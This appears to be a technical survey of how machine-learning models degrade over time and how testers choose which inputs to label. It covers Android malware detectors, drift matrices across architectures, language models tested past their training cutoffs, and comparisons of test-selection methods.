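Temporal test sets can be easy to make, since many records are already dated, but the dates must be reliable and cover a long enough period. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot can't show drift (change over time), no matter how a tester splits it.

### Random and time-ordered splits

Suppose a tester has three years of Android apps and sets aside a random tenth to test a malware detector. The training and test sets then both contain apps from every month. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so the training set will probably include at least one member of almost every family in the test set. A deployed detector, however, has to classify malware from families that didn't exist when its developers trained it. A time-ordered split imitates deployment by training on apps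 from before a chosen date and testing on later ones.

In the original 2019 version of *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues compared several splits of 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They tested Drebin, which uses features such as permissions, and MaMaDroid, which uses the pattern of calls between an app's functions. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1.

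| Split | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on later apps, test on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and benign apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row is realistic. In the third row, a detector can score well by recognizing which period an app comes from instead of whether it is malware, for instance from system functions that didn't exist earlier. Some of the gap between the first and last rows may come from the amount of training data instead of ageing, since the random split trains on nine-tenths of three years of apps and the time-ordered split trains on one year.

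In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) brought time-ordered testing to other fields, with five datasets and six tasks. For example, they trained a model on American school portraits from before 1970 to tell the sex of students, then tested it on later portraits. The table compares scores on held-out data from the training years with scores on later data. The scores are accuracies, except for predictions of hospital deaths, which are scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a measure of how well the model ranks patients by risk.

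| Task | Training years | Later years | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| School portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Hospital deaths | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| News topics from headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Subject of research papers from titles | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

The average drop is 20% in the abstract but 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting scores, in the table. Like WILDS, the benchmark includes only datasets with substantial drops, so neither figure describes a typical task. Yao and colleagues compared 13 training methods, including several meant to resist distribution shift, and no type of method consistently beat ordinary training. For instance, averaging a network's weights over the course of training raised accuracy on later portraits from 79.5% to 84.3% but lowered it on readmissions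 from 61.3% to 59.1%.

### What changes over time

Over time, the inputs, the class frequencies and the right answers can all change together. In the school portraits, hairstyles and clothes changed. On arXiv, which supplied the research papers, some subjects grew much faster than others, which is label shift. Yao and colleagues also note that "neural network attack" began as a computer security phrase and later became more common in machine learning. The same title could therefore belong to a different category in a later year, which is concept shift.

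A drop in accuracy on later data doesn't show what caused it. Yao and colleagues mention a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches. It worked very well in 2008 but predicted twice the actual number of cases in 2013. People may have searched for different things, or people who weren't ill may have made the same searches, and we can't tell which from the size of the error.

### The drift matrix

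The result of a single split depends on the cutoff date the tester chose. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) instead repeat the test for every possible cutoff. They divide the data into K periods and train one model on data through period 1, another on data through period 2, and so on. They test each model on a held-out 30% of the data from periods it trained on, and on all the data from later periods. The scores form a drift matrix, in which M(i, j) is the score on period j for the model trained through period i.

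Here is an invented example with three periods, in which every score is an accuracy.

| Trained through | Tested on period 1 | Tested on period 2 | Tested on period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Period 2 | 89 | 92 | 84 |
| Period 3 | 88 | 91 | 94 |

Holzinger and Colletti summarize the matrix with three numbers:

- The in-distribution score is the average of the diagonal, where the model is tested on the last period it trained on: (90 + 92 + 94) / 3 = 92.
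- The future score is the average of the entries where j is greater than i: (80 + 70 + 84) / 3 = 78.
- Decay is the in-distribution score minus the future score: 92 − 78 = 14. For error measures, where lower is better, they reverse the subtraction, so positive decay always means that performance got worse.

The two averages cover different periods. The in-distribution score counts each period once, while the future score leaves out period 1 and counts period 3 twice. Suppose the data from period 3 happened to be easier, adding six points to every score in the last column. Decay would fall from 14 to 12, although the models had aged just as much. Comparing scores within a column avoids this problem. On period 3, the model trained through period 2 is 10 points behind the newest model and the one trained through period 1 is 24 behind, however easy the period is. (The newest model has also seen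 more data, so part of this gap may come from the amount of training.)

### Which architectures age fastest?

Holzinger and Colletti computed drift matrices for 21 image models on all 37,921 portraits, which date from 1905 to 2013. They trained 12 of the models from scratch. For the other nine, they used frozen encoders pretrained on other images and added only a final layer for this task.

The convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns anywhere in the image, started near 92.8% accuracy and lost about 13.7 points on later years. The smallest multilayer perceptron (MLP), which takes an image as input in the form of an unstructured list of pixel values, started at 69.3% and lost 7.1 points. The frozen encoders lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points. The first column of the table is the sum of the next two, so it can differ slightly from these figures because of rounding. The last column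 divides the decay by the model's starting accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing.

| Model | In-distribution | Future | Decay | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 32% |
| Large residual network | 90.0 | 76.1 | 13.9 | 35% |
| Large MLP | 84.9 | 72.7 | 12.2 | 35% |
| ConvNeXt-S, frozen | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 31% |
| ViT-S16-IN21k, frozen | 72.2 | 61.8 | 10.4 | 47% |
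| Small MLP | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 37% |
| DINOv3-S, frozen | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50% |

(The paper's text calls 62.3% the small MLP's "starting accuracy", but its results table lists that figure as the future score, and adding the decay of 7.1 gives the starting accuracy reported elsewhere in the text.)

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the details that make a model accurate within one period are the first to lose their meaning. As evidence, they show which pixels most affect each model's answers. When they extended the training data from 1950 to 1970, the convolutional network's sensitivity narrowed from the cheeks and mouth to two spots at the eyes, while the MLP's stayed spread over the whole frame. They warn practitioners that the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust in deployment.

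The portrait results don't support this advice well. The large convolutional network had the highest accuracy on both in-distribution and future data. The models with small decay started with a smaller lead over guessing. As a share of that lead, the small MLP lost slightly more than the large convolutional network, and DINOv3-S lost half.

The advantage of frozen encoders also depends on which cutoffs are included in the average. Among models trained through 1944, the frozen encoders lost 21.4 points on average, the convolutional networks 16.7 and the MLPs 12.4. The overall scores look different partly because models with early cutoffs are tested on more later years. With 104 yearly periods, the earliest quarter of the cutoffs supplies about 44% of the entries in the future score. Some of those models had almost no training data. Every model's 1905 accuracy, averaged over five training runs,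 is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that the held-out set for that year contained two portraits. Yao and colleagues dropped the years before 1930 because they had too few examples.

The same problem affects the paper's forgetting curves, which plot average accuracy against years since training. The curves for all models converge near 50% at the longest gaps. But only models with the earliest cutoffs can be tested on data from a century later, and their accuracy was close to chance from the start.

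Decay is negative for two of the later cutoffs. Convolutional networks trained through 1978 were 5.3 points more accurate on later years than on 1978, probably because later portraits are easier. Yao and colleagues also found higher accuracy on portraits from 1991–96 than on those from 1981–86. The gain for the 2012 cutoff was 6.4 points, but chance could explain it, because the only later year is 2013 and the reported accuracies all fit a held-out set of just 38 portraits.

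Holzinger and Colletti used 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023 to train and test networks that predict the star rating. They measured squared error, averaged equally over the five ratings. Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, had in-distribution errors as low as 0.68, and their error rose by up to 0.128 on later reviews. Simple networks that ignore word order had in-distribution errors of about 0.76, which rose by 0.075 to 0.089. The ranking reversed for the earliest cutoff, where error on later reviews averaged 1.10 for the recurrent networks and 0.99 for the simple ones. But over the whole matrix, a small transformer had the lowest future error (0.776) and nearly the lowest in-distribution error.

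On arXiv papers from 2000 to 2025, the models trained for the task had in-distribution AUCs between 97.2% and 98.1% and lost only 2.7 to 3.4 points. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to the models' shared starting point, the output of RoBERTa, a pretrained language encoder that already captures a paper's topic. But RoBERTa dates from 2019, so a classifier trained through 2000 had indirect access to nearly two decades of later language. Its small decay is therefore weak evidence of how a system built in 2000 would have aged.

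Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge several limits. They tested three datasets, ran no significance tests and didn't match the model families for size. In several families, the smallest portrait models decayed less than the larger ones, so size and architecture are partly confounded. The text tasks have few classes and cover shorter periods. Holzinger and Colletti also describe how performance declines but don't isolate which visual or verbal cues cause the decline.

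### Malware detection over a decade

Temporal testing matured in malware research, where the data carry dates and attackers have a reason to change their methods. *TESSERACT* names two sources of inflated results. Temporal bias comes from splits that give the detector knowledge of the future or otherwise create impossible conditions. Spatial bias comes from an unrealistic proportion of malware. Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules to prevent them:

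1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, malicious and benign apps must come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test set must match its share in the world, which they estimate at about 10% for Android.

The third rule matters because F1 depends on how common malware is. With 90% malware in both training and testing, Drebin scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, even with a time-ordered split. A program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on the same test.

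To compare detectors over a long period, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced area under time (AUT). If f(1), …, f(N) are a detector's scores in N successive test periods, then

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2

Scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 give an AUT of (0.8 + 0.5)/2, or 0.65. Over 24 months, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features. A random split had suggested that Drebin and DeepDrebin were about equally good. AUT doesn't show when a detector fails, since a constant score of 0.65 gives the same result as the three falling scores. Drebin was better than DeepDrebin for the first few months, so a firm that retrains often might prefer Drebin.

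The *LAMDA* benchmark extends testing to 2025. F1 fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered from 2019 to 2022 and fell again between 2023 and 2024. A detector may therefore look stable over two or three years only because the data did not change much in that period.

Haque and colleagues departed from the third rule by aiming for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, so that the data would cover more malware families. The even split raises the starting score more than the later ones. LightGBM, a detector built from decision trees, fell from an F1 of 97.5 on held-out months to 59.5 on data from 2016–17 and 47.2 on data from 2018–25. Given its error rates, its F1 would still have fallen from about 88 to about 49 if 10% of the apps had been malware.

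*LAMDA* suggests that false alarms stayed rare because benign apps changed little. But *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) found that benign apps moved further from their 2013 state than malware did, especially in their function calls. The study collected 858,859 apps from the same years and recorded each app's file contents, its behaviour in a test environment and its pattern of function calls. A likelier explanation for the few false alarms is that the detector flags only apps that resemble malware it has seen. It would then correctly pass new benign apps but miss new malware, which matches the *LAMDA* results.

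Kamol and colleagues trained only on apps from 2013. Using file contents alone, LightGBM scored 91.6 on apps from 2014, 40.3 on 2016–17 and 35.7 on 2018–25. Combining all three types of data raised the 2018–25 score to 47.9, but scores varied so much between years that the size of this gain is uncertain. Detectors that each used one type of data agreed less over time, and by 2024 they agreed less often than chance would predict. A firm could monitor this agreement without labelling any apps.

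New labels helped more, but the benefit depends heavily on the method. One method, which picks 400 apps a month for labelling and retrains the detector, scored 87.0 on 2016–17 and 70.5 on 2018–25 using file contents. A second method, CADE, scored only 52.2 and 20.6. The 2024 version of *TESSERACT* warns that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

Some detectors degrade much more slowly, at least at first. *AsmRAG* (2026) split a test set spanning June 2023 to December 2024 into four successive parts. The F1 of EMBER, an established detector, fell from 0.948 on the first part to 0.905 on the last.

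### Language models after their training cutoff

A language model learns from text collected up to some date, its training cutoff. Testers often compare its scores on questions from before and after this date. A drop may mean that the model lacks knowledge of later events, that the later questions are harder, or that the model memorized the earlier ones. Only memorization makes the earlier score a misleading measure of skill.

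In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) aimed to measure missing knowledge. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, 9,000 in all. Each question was about a financial fact first published that month, such as a central bank's interest rate decision, which a model can't reliably work out from earlier information. For each model, they fitted monthly accuracy with a curve that starts flat at a high level, falls in a straight line and ends flat at a low level. They called the first month at the low level the boundary.

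| Model | Official cutoff | Measured boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

Official cutoff dates can be misleading dividing lines. GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach its low level until four months after its official cutoff, so a test that used the official date might treat facts the model already knew as new. Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5: February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the end of its training data. The measured dates are also uncertain. When Li and colleagues resampled the questions, most of the boundaries for Haiku 4.5 fell between July 2024 and April 2025.

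Four older Qwen2.5 models were given the same questions to check whether later questions were harder, and they scored close to 25% throughout. This is weak evidence, because guessing among four options would give 25%, and a model that is already guessing can't do much worse on harder questions. The differences between the newer models are more convincing. Haiku 4.5 fell from 37.0% to 27.2% between January and February 2025, more than a year before GPT-6 Astra reached its low level, so the questions from that winter can't have been impossible for every model.

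Li and colleagues separated knowledge from difficulty more successfully with company earnings. They asked models to recall a company's earnings per share for a given quarter and, separately, to forecast it from documents available before the quarter began. For results published after its boundary, GPT-5.6 Sol's recall fell from 87.3% to 31.3%. An older control model's recall fell by about nine points on the same questions, so changed difficulty explains only a small part of the drop. Forecast errors roughly doubled for all four models tested, but they rose about as much for the control. A tester who saw only one new model's forecasts could have mistaken a harder period for the loss of leaked knowledge.

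*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) uses models with different cutoffs in a similar way. Questions about the last quarter of 2024 fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek's Brier score, which measures squared error in probability forecasts, was 0.136, against 0.204 for GPT-5.1 (lower is better), even though DeepSeek was told to ignore what it knew. The paper says only the cutoff differs, but the models differ too, and DeepSeek may forecast better. Testing both models on questions from after both cutoffs would show how much of the gap remains.

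Many before-and-after tests have weaker controls. *LongSocialBench* (2026) compares Stack Exchange discussions from 2008–18 with Hacker News discussions from early 2026, and finds no consistent advantage for the older ones. A difference between the two websites could have cancelled out any effect of memorization. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) compares more closely matched sets of operating-system crashes. Of the 46 parts of the system with crashes before the cutoff, 38 also appear in the later set, and the shares of very small repairs are similar, at 42% and 47%.

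*DSEffi-Bench* (2026) splits 1,000 programming tasks by date at June 2024. On average, pass rates were slightly lower on the later tasks. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.6% to 60.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 59.3% to 63.5%. With only 96 later tasks, each score on them has a sampling error of about five points. The dividing date is also too early to rule out that these models trained on some of the later tasks, since even the older GPT-5.1 has a training cutoff of September 2024.

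A model may do better on older data because it memorized widely discussed examples, and this can look like an effect of time. *AssayBench* (2026) tests predictions of laboratory results, and Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do worse on newer studies. Citation counts largely explained the pattern. Newer studies have had less time to gather citations, and a widely discussed result is more likely to appear in training data. Memorization is sometimes visible in a model's answers. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) found that some models answered questions about software projects with nearly word-for-word copies of accepted Stack Overflow answers.

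Several other tests found no clear drop. In *InteractBench* (2026), six models' scores on programming problems changed only gradually with the year of the problem. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent decline on recent exams. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) showed in *Test of Time* that the lack of a drop doesn't rule out that models memorized the older questions.

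In one study, researchers used a language model to turn theorems from mathematics and physics papers, dated May 2023 to June 2025, into 1,643 multi-step reasoning problems. Across eight models and both subjects, accuracy was 2.2 points higher on problems from papers published after the training cutoff than on those from before it. The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of some of the same papers. On these, three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after the cutoff, and scores dropped by 3.5 to 5.3 points in a similar test with an earlier set of papers. The source papers were equally old in both formats, but only the fill-in-the-blank questions kept the original wording. The researchers also had a language model rewrite the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark known for a clear drop after the cutoff. The solutions stayed the same, and the drop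 disappeared.

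## How is a suite built from all four kinds, and which inputs get labelled?

Corrupted and adversarial inputs keep the labels of the inputs they came from, but natural and temporal inputs often arrive without labels. A firm can collect millions of photographs or apps from its users but afford to label only a few hundred. That number is its labelling budget, and test selection is the choice of which inputs to label. The widest comparison of selection methods so far is the 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, who built one suite covering images, text and Android apps.

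### A suite of 30 settings

The suite uses four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), IMDb (positive or negative film reviews), AndroZoo (malicious or benign apps) and Udacity (driving-camera frames for predicting the steering angle). Zhang and colleagues tested 13 neural networks on the original test sets, then one network per dataset on shifted pools of inputs. Of the 30 resulting settings, 13 are original, three corrupted, four adversarial, four natural and two temporal, and four have label shift.

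They built the suite partly because their survey of 26 earlier papers found that those papers rarely used natural data and never used label shift. Of the 26, 23 used images, two used text and one used Android apps. The new suite fills these gaps unevenly. For instance, both temporal pools contain Android apps and are used to test the same network.

Each shifted pool is half in-distribution (ID) and half OOD, like the inputs of a system that still receives plenty of familiar data. For label shift, the researchers changed the class frequencies, for example to 80% malicious apps. The accuracy on a mixed pool averages two numbers that may be far apart. If the ID half is as easy as the original test set, then

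accuracy on the shifted half = 2 × accuracy on the pool − accuracy on the original set

LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, scored 98.68% on the original digits and 92.07% on the corrupted pool, so it scored about 85.5% on the corrupted half. The table gives the accuracy on each pool, with the calculated accuracy on the shifted half in brackets.

| Data and model | Original | Corrupted | Adversarial | Natural | Temporal | Label shift |
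|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet-5 | 98.7 | 92.1 (85.5) | 50.1 (1.4) | 92.8 (86.8) | – | 99.0 |
| Film reviews, small transformer | 87.6 | 75.0 (62.4) | 42.9 (−1.8) | 78.9 (70.2) | – | 88.0 |
| Android apps, DeepDrebin | 99.2 | – | 57.3 (15.3) | 84.5 (69.7) | 96.3 and 96.4 (93.4 and 93.5) | 97.8 |
| Steering angles, Epoch | 98.4 | 97.2 | 56.1 | 98.4 | – | 95.9 |

An accuracy of −1.8% is impossible. A split of 49 to 51 instead of 50 to 50 would explain it, so the figures in brackets are approximate at best.

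But the reported accuracy may be wrong. For the attacked film reviews, the paper reports that one selection method misjudged accuracy by 65.65 points, but no estimate between 0% and 100% could be that far from the reported accuracy of 42.9%. The attacked Android apps have the same problem, with an error of 90.29 points and a reported accuracy of 57.3%. Random samples from these two pools suggest accuracies of about 69% and 91%, which would put the attacked halves at about 50% and 83%. Of the three attacked classification pools, only the digits pool has consistent figures.

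Subtracting the percentages doesn't work for the steering model, because its "accuracy" is 1 minus the root mean squared error (RMSE), and RMSEs can't be averaged the way squared errors can. That subtraction would give the attacked half a score of about 14%, while the same calculation on the squared errors gives about 38%.

Most of the Android apps are benign, so a detector that still classifies benign apps correctly can miss much of the new malware and score above 90%. This may be why the temporal figures for Android look mild compared with the steep decline in *LAMDA*.

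### Three reasons to label an input

A tester may want labels to find faults, estimate accuracy, or improve the model by retraining it. Earlier studies had tested most selection methods for only one of these aims, and none for all three. Zhang and colleagues scored 15 methods on each aim.

A tester looking for faults wants the selected inputs to include as many of the model's errors as possible. Many errors may share one cause, so the researchers also grouped the misclassified inputs by similarity and counted the clusters. To check that clusters correspond to causes, they retrained a model on 85% of one cluster, then tested it on the rest of that cluster and on the other clusters. Accuracy rose by an average of 67 to 87 percentage points on the same cluster, depending on the dataset, and by 16 to 32 points on the others. The clusters therefore correspond to causes, but they are not fully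 separate.

To estimate accuracy, the tester wants the selected inputs to be typical of the pool. The score is the absolute difference between the model's accuracy on the selected inputs and on the whole pool.

For retraining, the score is the gain in accuracy on the inputs the tester did not select, so that examples the model has just trained on do not count towards it.

### How the methods choose

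DeepGini selects the inputs about which the model is least certain. A classifier gives each class i a probability pᵢ, and

DeepGini(x) = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²)

Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of about 0.04, while 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give 0.58. The method needs only the model's output, so it takes little computing. It can miss inputs that the model gets wrong with high confidence, because they receive low scores.

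Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA), which Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced in 2019, compares a new input with the training data. It uses the network's activations, the numbers that its neurons produce for an input. Let a(x) be the activations for a new input x that the model assigns to class c. The tester finds the training example x₁ from class c whose activations are nearest to a(x), and then the example x₂ from any other class whose activations are nearest to a(x₁):

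DSA(x) = distance from a(x) to a(x₁) ÷ distance from a(x₁) to a(x₂)

If x is 2 units from its nearest neighbour in class c, and that neighbour is 8 units from another class, DSA is 0.25. If x is 6 units from that neighbour instead, DSA is 0.75. A high value means x lies far from the examples of its supposed class, relative to the gap between classes. DSA needs access to the training data and the network's internals, so a tester can't use it on a model that only returns answers.

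Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. It is modelled on code coverage in ordinary software testing, which measures how much of a program's code the tests have run. A finer version, k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), divides the range of values each neuron takes in training into k parts and counts how many parts the tests reach.

*Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, 2019) argues that measures based on code are a poor fit for neural networks, which spread their computation widely and have many more neurons than they need. It proposes measures of uncertainty instead. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 89 papers on coverage, still lists the relationship between coverage and the aims of testing among the unsolved problems.

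Most of the other methods select varied inputs or try to match the pool's distribution. For example, geometric diversity selects inputs whose features differ from one another. Random selection is the baseline.

### Finding errors and estimating accuracy

Zhang and colleagues used budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs, an average of 125. The table covers the 22 classification settings. The error counts for the last four methods and neuron coverage's error in estimated accuracy are calculated from other figures in the paper.

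| Method | Errors found, out of 125 inputs | Error in estimated accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | 105 | 73.1 |
| DeepGini | 59 | 35.9 |
| DeepEST | 43 | 22.7 |
| Random choice | 16 | 2.0 |
| Geometric diversity | 16 | 2.2 |
| Neuron coverage | 9 | 13.8 |

DSA is by far the best method for finding errors and by far the worst for estimating accuracy, because most of the inputs it selects are ones the model gets wrong. If 105 of 125 selected inputs are errors, the model's accuracy on them is 16%, but its average accuracy on the pools is about 86%. Any method that concentrates errors in its selection will greatly underestimate the model's accuracy.

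Random choice does about as well as sampling theory predicts. For a true accuracy p and n randomly chosen inputs, the average size of the error is roughly

0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p at 90% and n at 125, the formula gives 2.1 points. Its average over the 22 settings and four budgets is about 2.2 points, and Zhang and colleagues measured 1.97. None of the four methods designed for estimating accuracy did better on average.

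This comparison may be unfair to DeepEST, which deliberately picks likely errors, because the study estimates accuracy as the plain accuracy on the selected inputs. A tester who oversamples likely errors can correct for it with weights. Suppose a method flags 100 inputs in a pool of 1,000 as risky. The tester labels 50 random flagged inputs and finds 30 errors, then labels 50 random unflagged inputs and finds one. The plain accuracy is 69%. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimate of 60 errors among the flagged inputs and 18 among the rest, for an accuracy of 92.2%. The tester has found 31 errors and still has a fair estimate, which wouldn't be possible after labelling only the 100 riskiest inputs.

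Neuron coverage found fewer errors than random choice in the classification settings, which supports Ma and colleagues' criticism. But for steering angles it found more than any other method, averaging 66 against about 38 for random choice. DeepGini and DSA were not in that comparison because the researchers applied them only to models that output class probabilities.

Many errors can share a few causes. In an extra check with budgets of 500 to 1,000 film reviews, DSA's selections contained an average of 610 errors in only 2.7 clusters, while those of distribution-aware test selection (DAT) contained 193 errors in 16.7 clusters. DAT first uses a detector to divide the pool into ID and OOD inputs, then takes the most uncertain ID inputs and a random sample of the OOD ones. A developer who wants a list of different problems to fix may therefore prefer DAT for text.

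### Selecting inputs for retraining

The choice of method mattered less for retraining. KMNC gave the largest average gain in the classification settings, at 4.37 points, followed by geometric diversity at 4.31. DAT, which Hu and colleagues designed for retraining, gained 4.01. Over all 30 settings, random selection gained 4.04 points and the best method gained 4.46.

These averages depend heavily on the adversarial pools. KMNC gained about 37 points on the attacked digits, and this one setting accounts for 1.7 points of its 4.37-point average gain. Retraining lowered accuracy in several of the original and mildly shifted settings, probably because the model had little left to learn from a few more familiar examples.

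Retraining on DSA's selections lowered the Android detector's accuracy by 23 points on the 2018 pool and 28 on the 2019 pool. The detector had misclassified nearly every app in those selections. For Android, the researchers retrained on the selected apps alone, so the retraining data lacked the ordinary cases that would have kept the detector balanced.

Retraining on the selected inputs together with the old training data is usually safer than retraining on the selected inputs alone. Hu and colleagues compared the two approaches by retraining 71,280 models on images and text. When the whole pool was out-of-distribution and they labelled 10% of it, retraining on the new data alone raised accuracy on shifted data by 29.7 points but lowered it on the original test set by 27.4. Retraining on old and new data together raised accuracy on shifted data by 25.9 points and left the original accuracy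 almost unchanged.

In their results, the models started at an average accuracy of 34.9% on fully shifted data. The table shows the average gain from retraining on old and new data together, and how much each increase in the budget adds.

| Share of the pool labelled | Gain on shifted data (points) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8.4 |
| 3% | 13.7 |
| 5% | 18.4 |
| 10% | 25.9 |
| 100% | 47.8 |

The first 10% of the labels produced more than half of the total gain. For the image datasets, 10% of the pool was 1,000 images, far more than the 50 to 200 inputs in most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

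### Does the best method depend on the shift?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that testers don't need to change methods when the kind of shift changes. The evidence is good for finding errors, where DSA was in the top statistical group in 21 of the 22 classification settings. The exception was an original, unshifted test set. For estimating accuracy, random and diverse selection stayed near the top throughout, although a method that matches the pool's distribution had a slightly lower error under label shift (1.06 points, against 1.59 for random selection).

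The conclusion is less certain for retraining, where rankings changed with the budget even in Zhang and colleagues' results. One diversity method went from last place with 50 inputs to first with 200. Zhang and colleagues also used a fixed half-and-half mixture in their pools, while Hu and colleagues tested 11 mixtures. The table shows how often each method produced the most accurate retrained model, in about 192 comparisons per row. Multiple-boundary clustering and prioritization (MCP) picks inputs for which the model's top two classes are nearly tied, and cross entropy-based sampling (CES) picks inputs meant to match the pool's distribution.

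| OOD share of the pool | Entropy | DeepGini | MCP | CES | DSA | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 16 | 9 | 47 | 21 | 90 |
| 70% | 20 | 25 | 26 | 37 | 21 | 64 |
| 50% | 23 | 40 | 45 | 22 | 33 | 29 |
| 20% | 60 | 66 | 42 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

When most of the pool is unfamiliar, the model needs a representative sample, which random selection provides. When only a few inputs are unfamiliar, the model tends to be uncertain about exactly those, so entropy and DeepGini select them. The amount of shifted data can therefore matter more than the kind of shift, but this effect can't be seen in a study where every pool is half shifted and half unshifted.

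Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSel*, also found less stable rankings. They tested 68 fine-tuned image models, each adapted from an existing model with a little new data, under weak, medium and strong shift. Their own method, which searches for inputs on which the fine-tuned model and its predecessor behave differently, always came first, but the runner-up varied with the model, the strength of the shift and the budget.

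Zhang and colleagues' rankings call for caution for other reasons too. Their networks have between about 7,000 and 19 million parameters, and several of the designs are decades old. They tested the larger budgets on only one network. At least one set of results seems to contain a copying error, because the cluster counts for corrupted film reviews match those for customer reviews for all 15 methods.

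### Ranking the whole pool

A tester who doesn't know the labelling budget in advance can rank every input and label from the top until the budget runs out. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) published such a ranking method in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*. They argue that models tend to fail on ambiguous inputs, which lie between two classes, and on atypical inputs, which lie far from all the training examples but much closer to one class than to any other. DeepGini may miss atypical inputs because the model can be confident about them.

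Their method, DuFP, measures how densely the training examples of each class surround an input, using the activations of the network's last hidden layer. It then computes two scores:

ambiguity = probability of the strongest rival class ÷ probability of the predicted class

atypicality = 1 ÷ density of the predicted class around the input

The probabilities come from these densities and the class frequencies, not from the network's own output. DuFP takes the logarithm of each score, rescales both results to the range 0 to 1, and adds them, normally with weights of 0.8 for ambiguity and 0.2 for atypicality.

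The usual measure of a ranking is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). If N inputs include M errors, at positions T₁ to T_M in the ranking, then

APFD = 1 − (T₁ + T₂ + … + T_M)/(N × M) + 1/(2N)

With two errors among ten inputs, at positions 1 and 4, APFD is 1 − 5/20 + 1/20, or 80%. A random order scores about 50%.

Li and colleagues tested DuFP on four image datasets and two text datasets, each in clean, corrupted and adversarial versions. DuFP ranked first in 14 of the 18 cases and second in the other four. The table gives averages over all six datasets, except for DSA, which is averaged over five.

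| Method | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuFP | 87.7 | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| DeepGini | 85.4 | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| Neuron coverage | 48.9 | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| DSA, by class | 50.1 | 50.2 | 49.9 |

DuFP's advantage over DeepGini is small except on adversarial inputs. On three of the image datasets, DeepGini ranked the adversarial pool about as well as random ordering would. On ImageNet-100, which contains photographs in 100 classes, DuFP led by less than a point in all three versions. Li and colleagues had reduced the weight on atypicality to 0.01 for this dataset, so DuFP relied almost entirely on ambiguity. DuFP took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes per dataset and DeepGini took less than a tenth of a second, but both are quick compared with labelling thousands of inputs by hand.

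The lower APFD scores on shifted pools may be due to the model's higher error rate rather than to worse rankings. A perfect ranking, which puts all M errors in a pool of N inputs at the top, scores 1 − M/(2N). The maximum is therefore 95% if the model gets 10% of the pool wrong, and 70% if it gets 60% wrong. APFD can fairly compare two methods on the same pool, but not one method's results on pools with different error rates.

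DSA's result does not contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found it the best method for finding errors, because the two studies used it differently. Zhang and colleagues selected the inputs with the highest DSA. Li and colleagues calculated DSA separately for each class, divided its values into ranges, and favoured inputs that reached a range not yet covered. This spreads the selection across surprising and unsurprising inputs, so a score near 50% is to be expected. The score is evidence against using DSA as a coverage measure, but not against ranking inputs by DSA.

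### Are the altered inputs valid tests?

An altered input can keep its original label only if that label is still correct. This is a serious concern with automatic test generators, which may alter an image repeatedly in search of new errors. Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) argued in *Cats are not fish* that such tools should take account of the training distribution. A model trained to recognize cats isn't faulty just because it fails on a fish. They found that retraining that took account of the distribution outperformed retraining that didn't by up to 21.5%.

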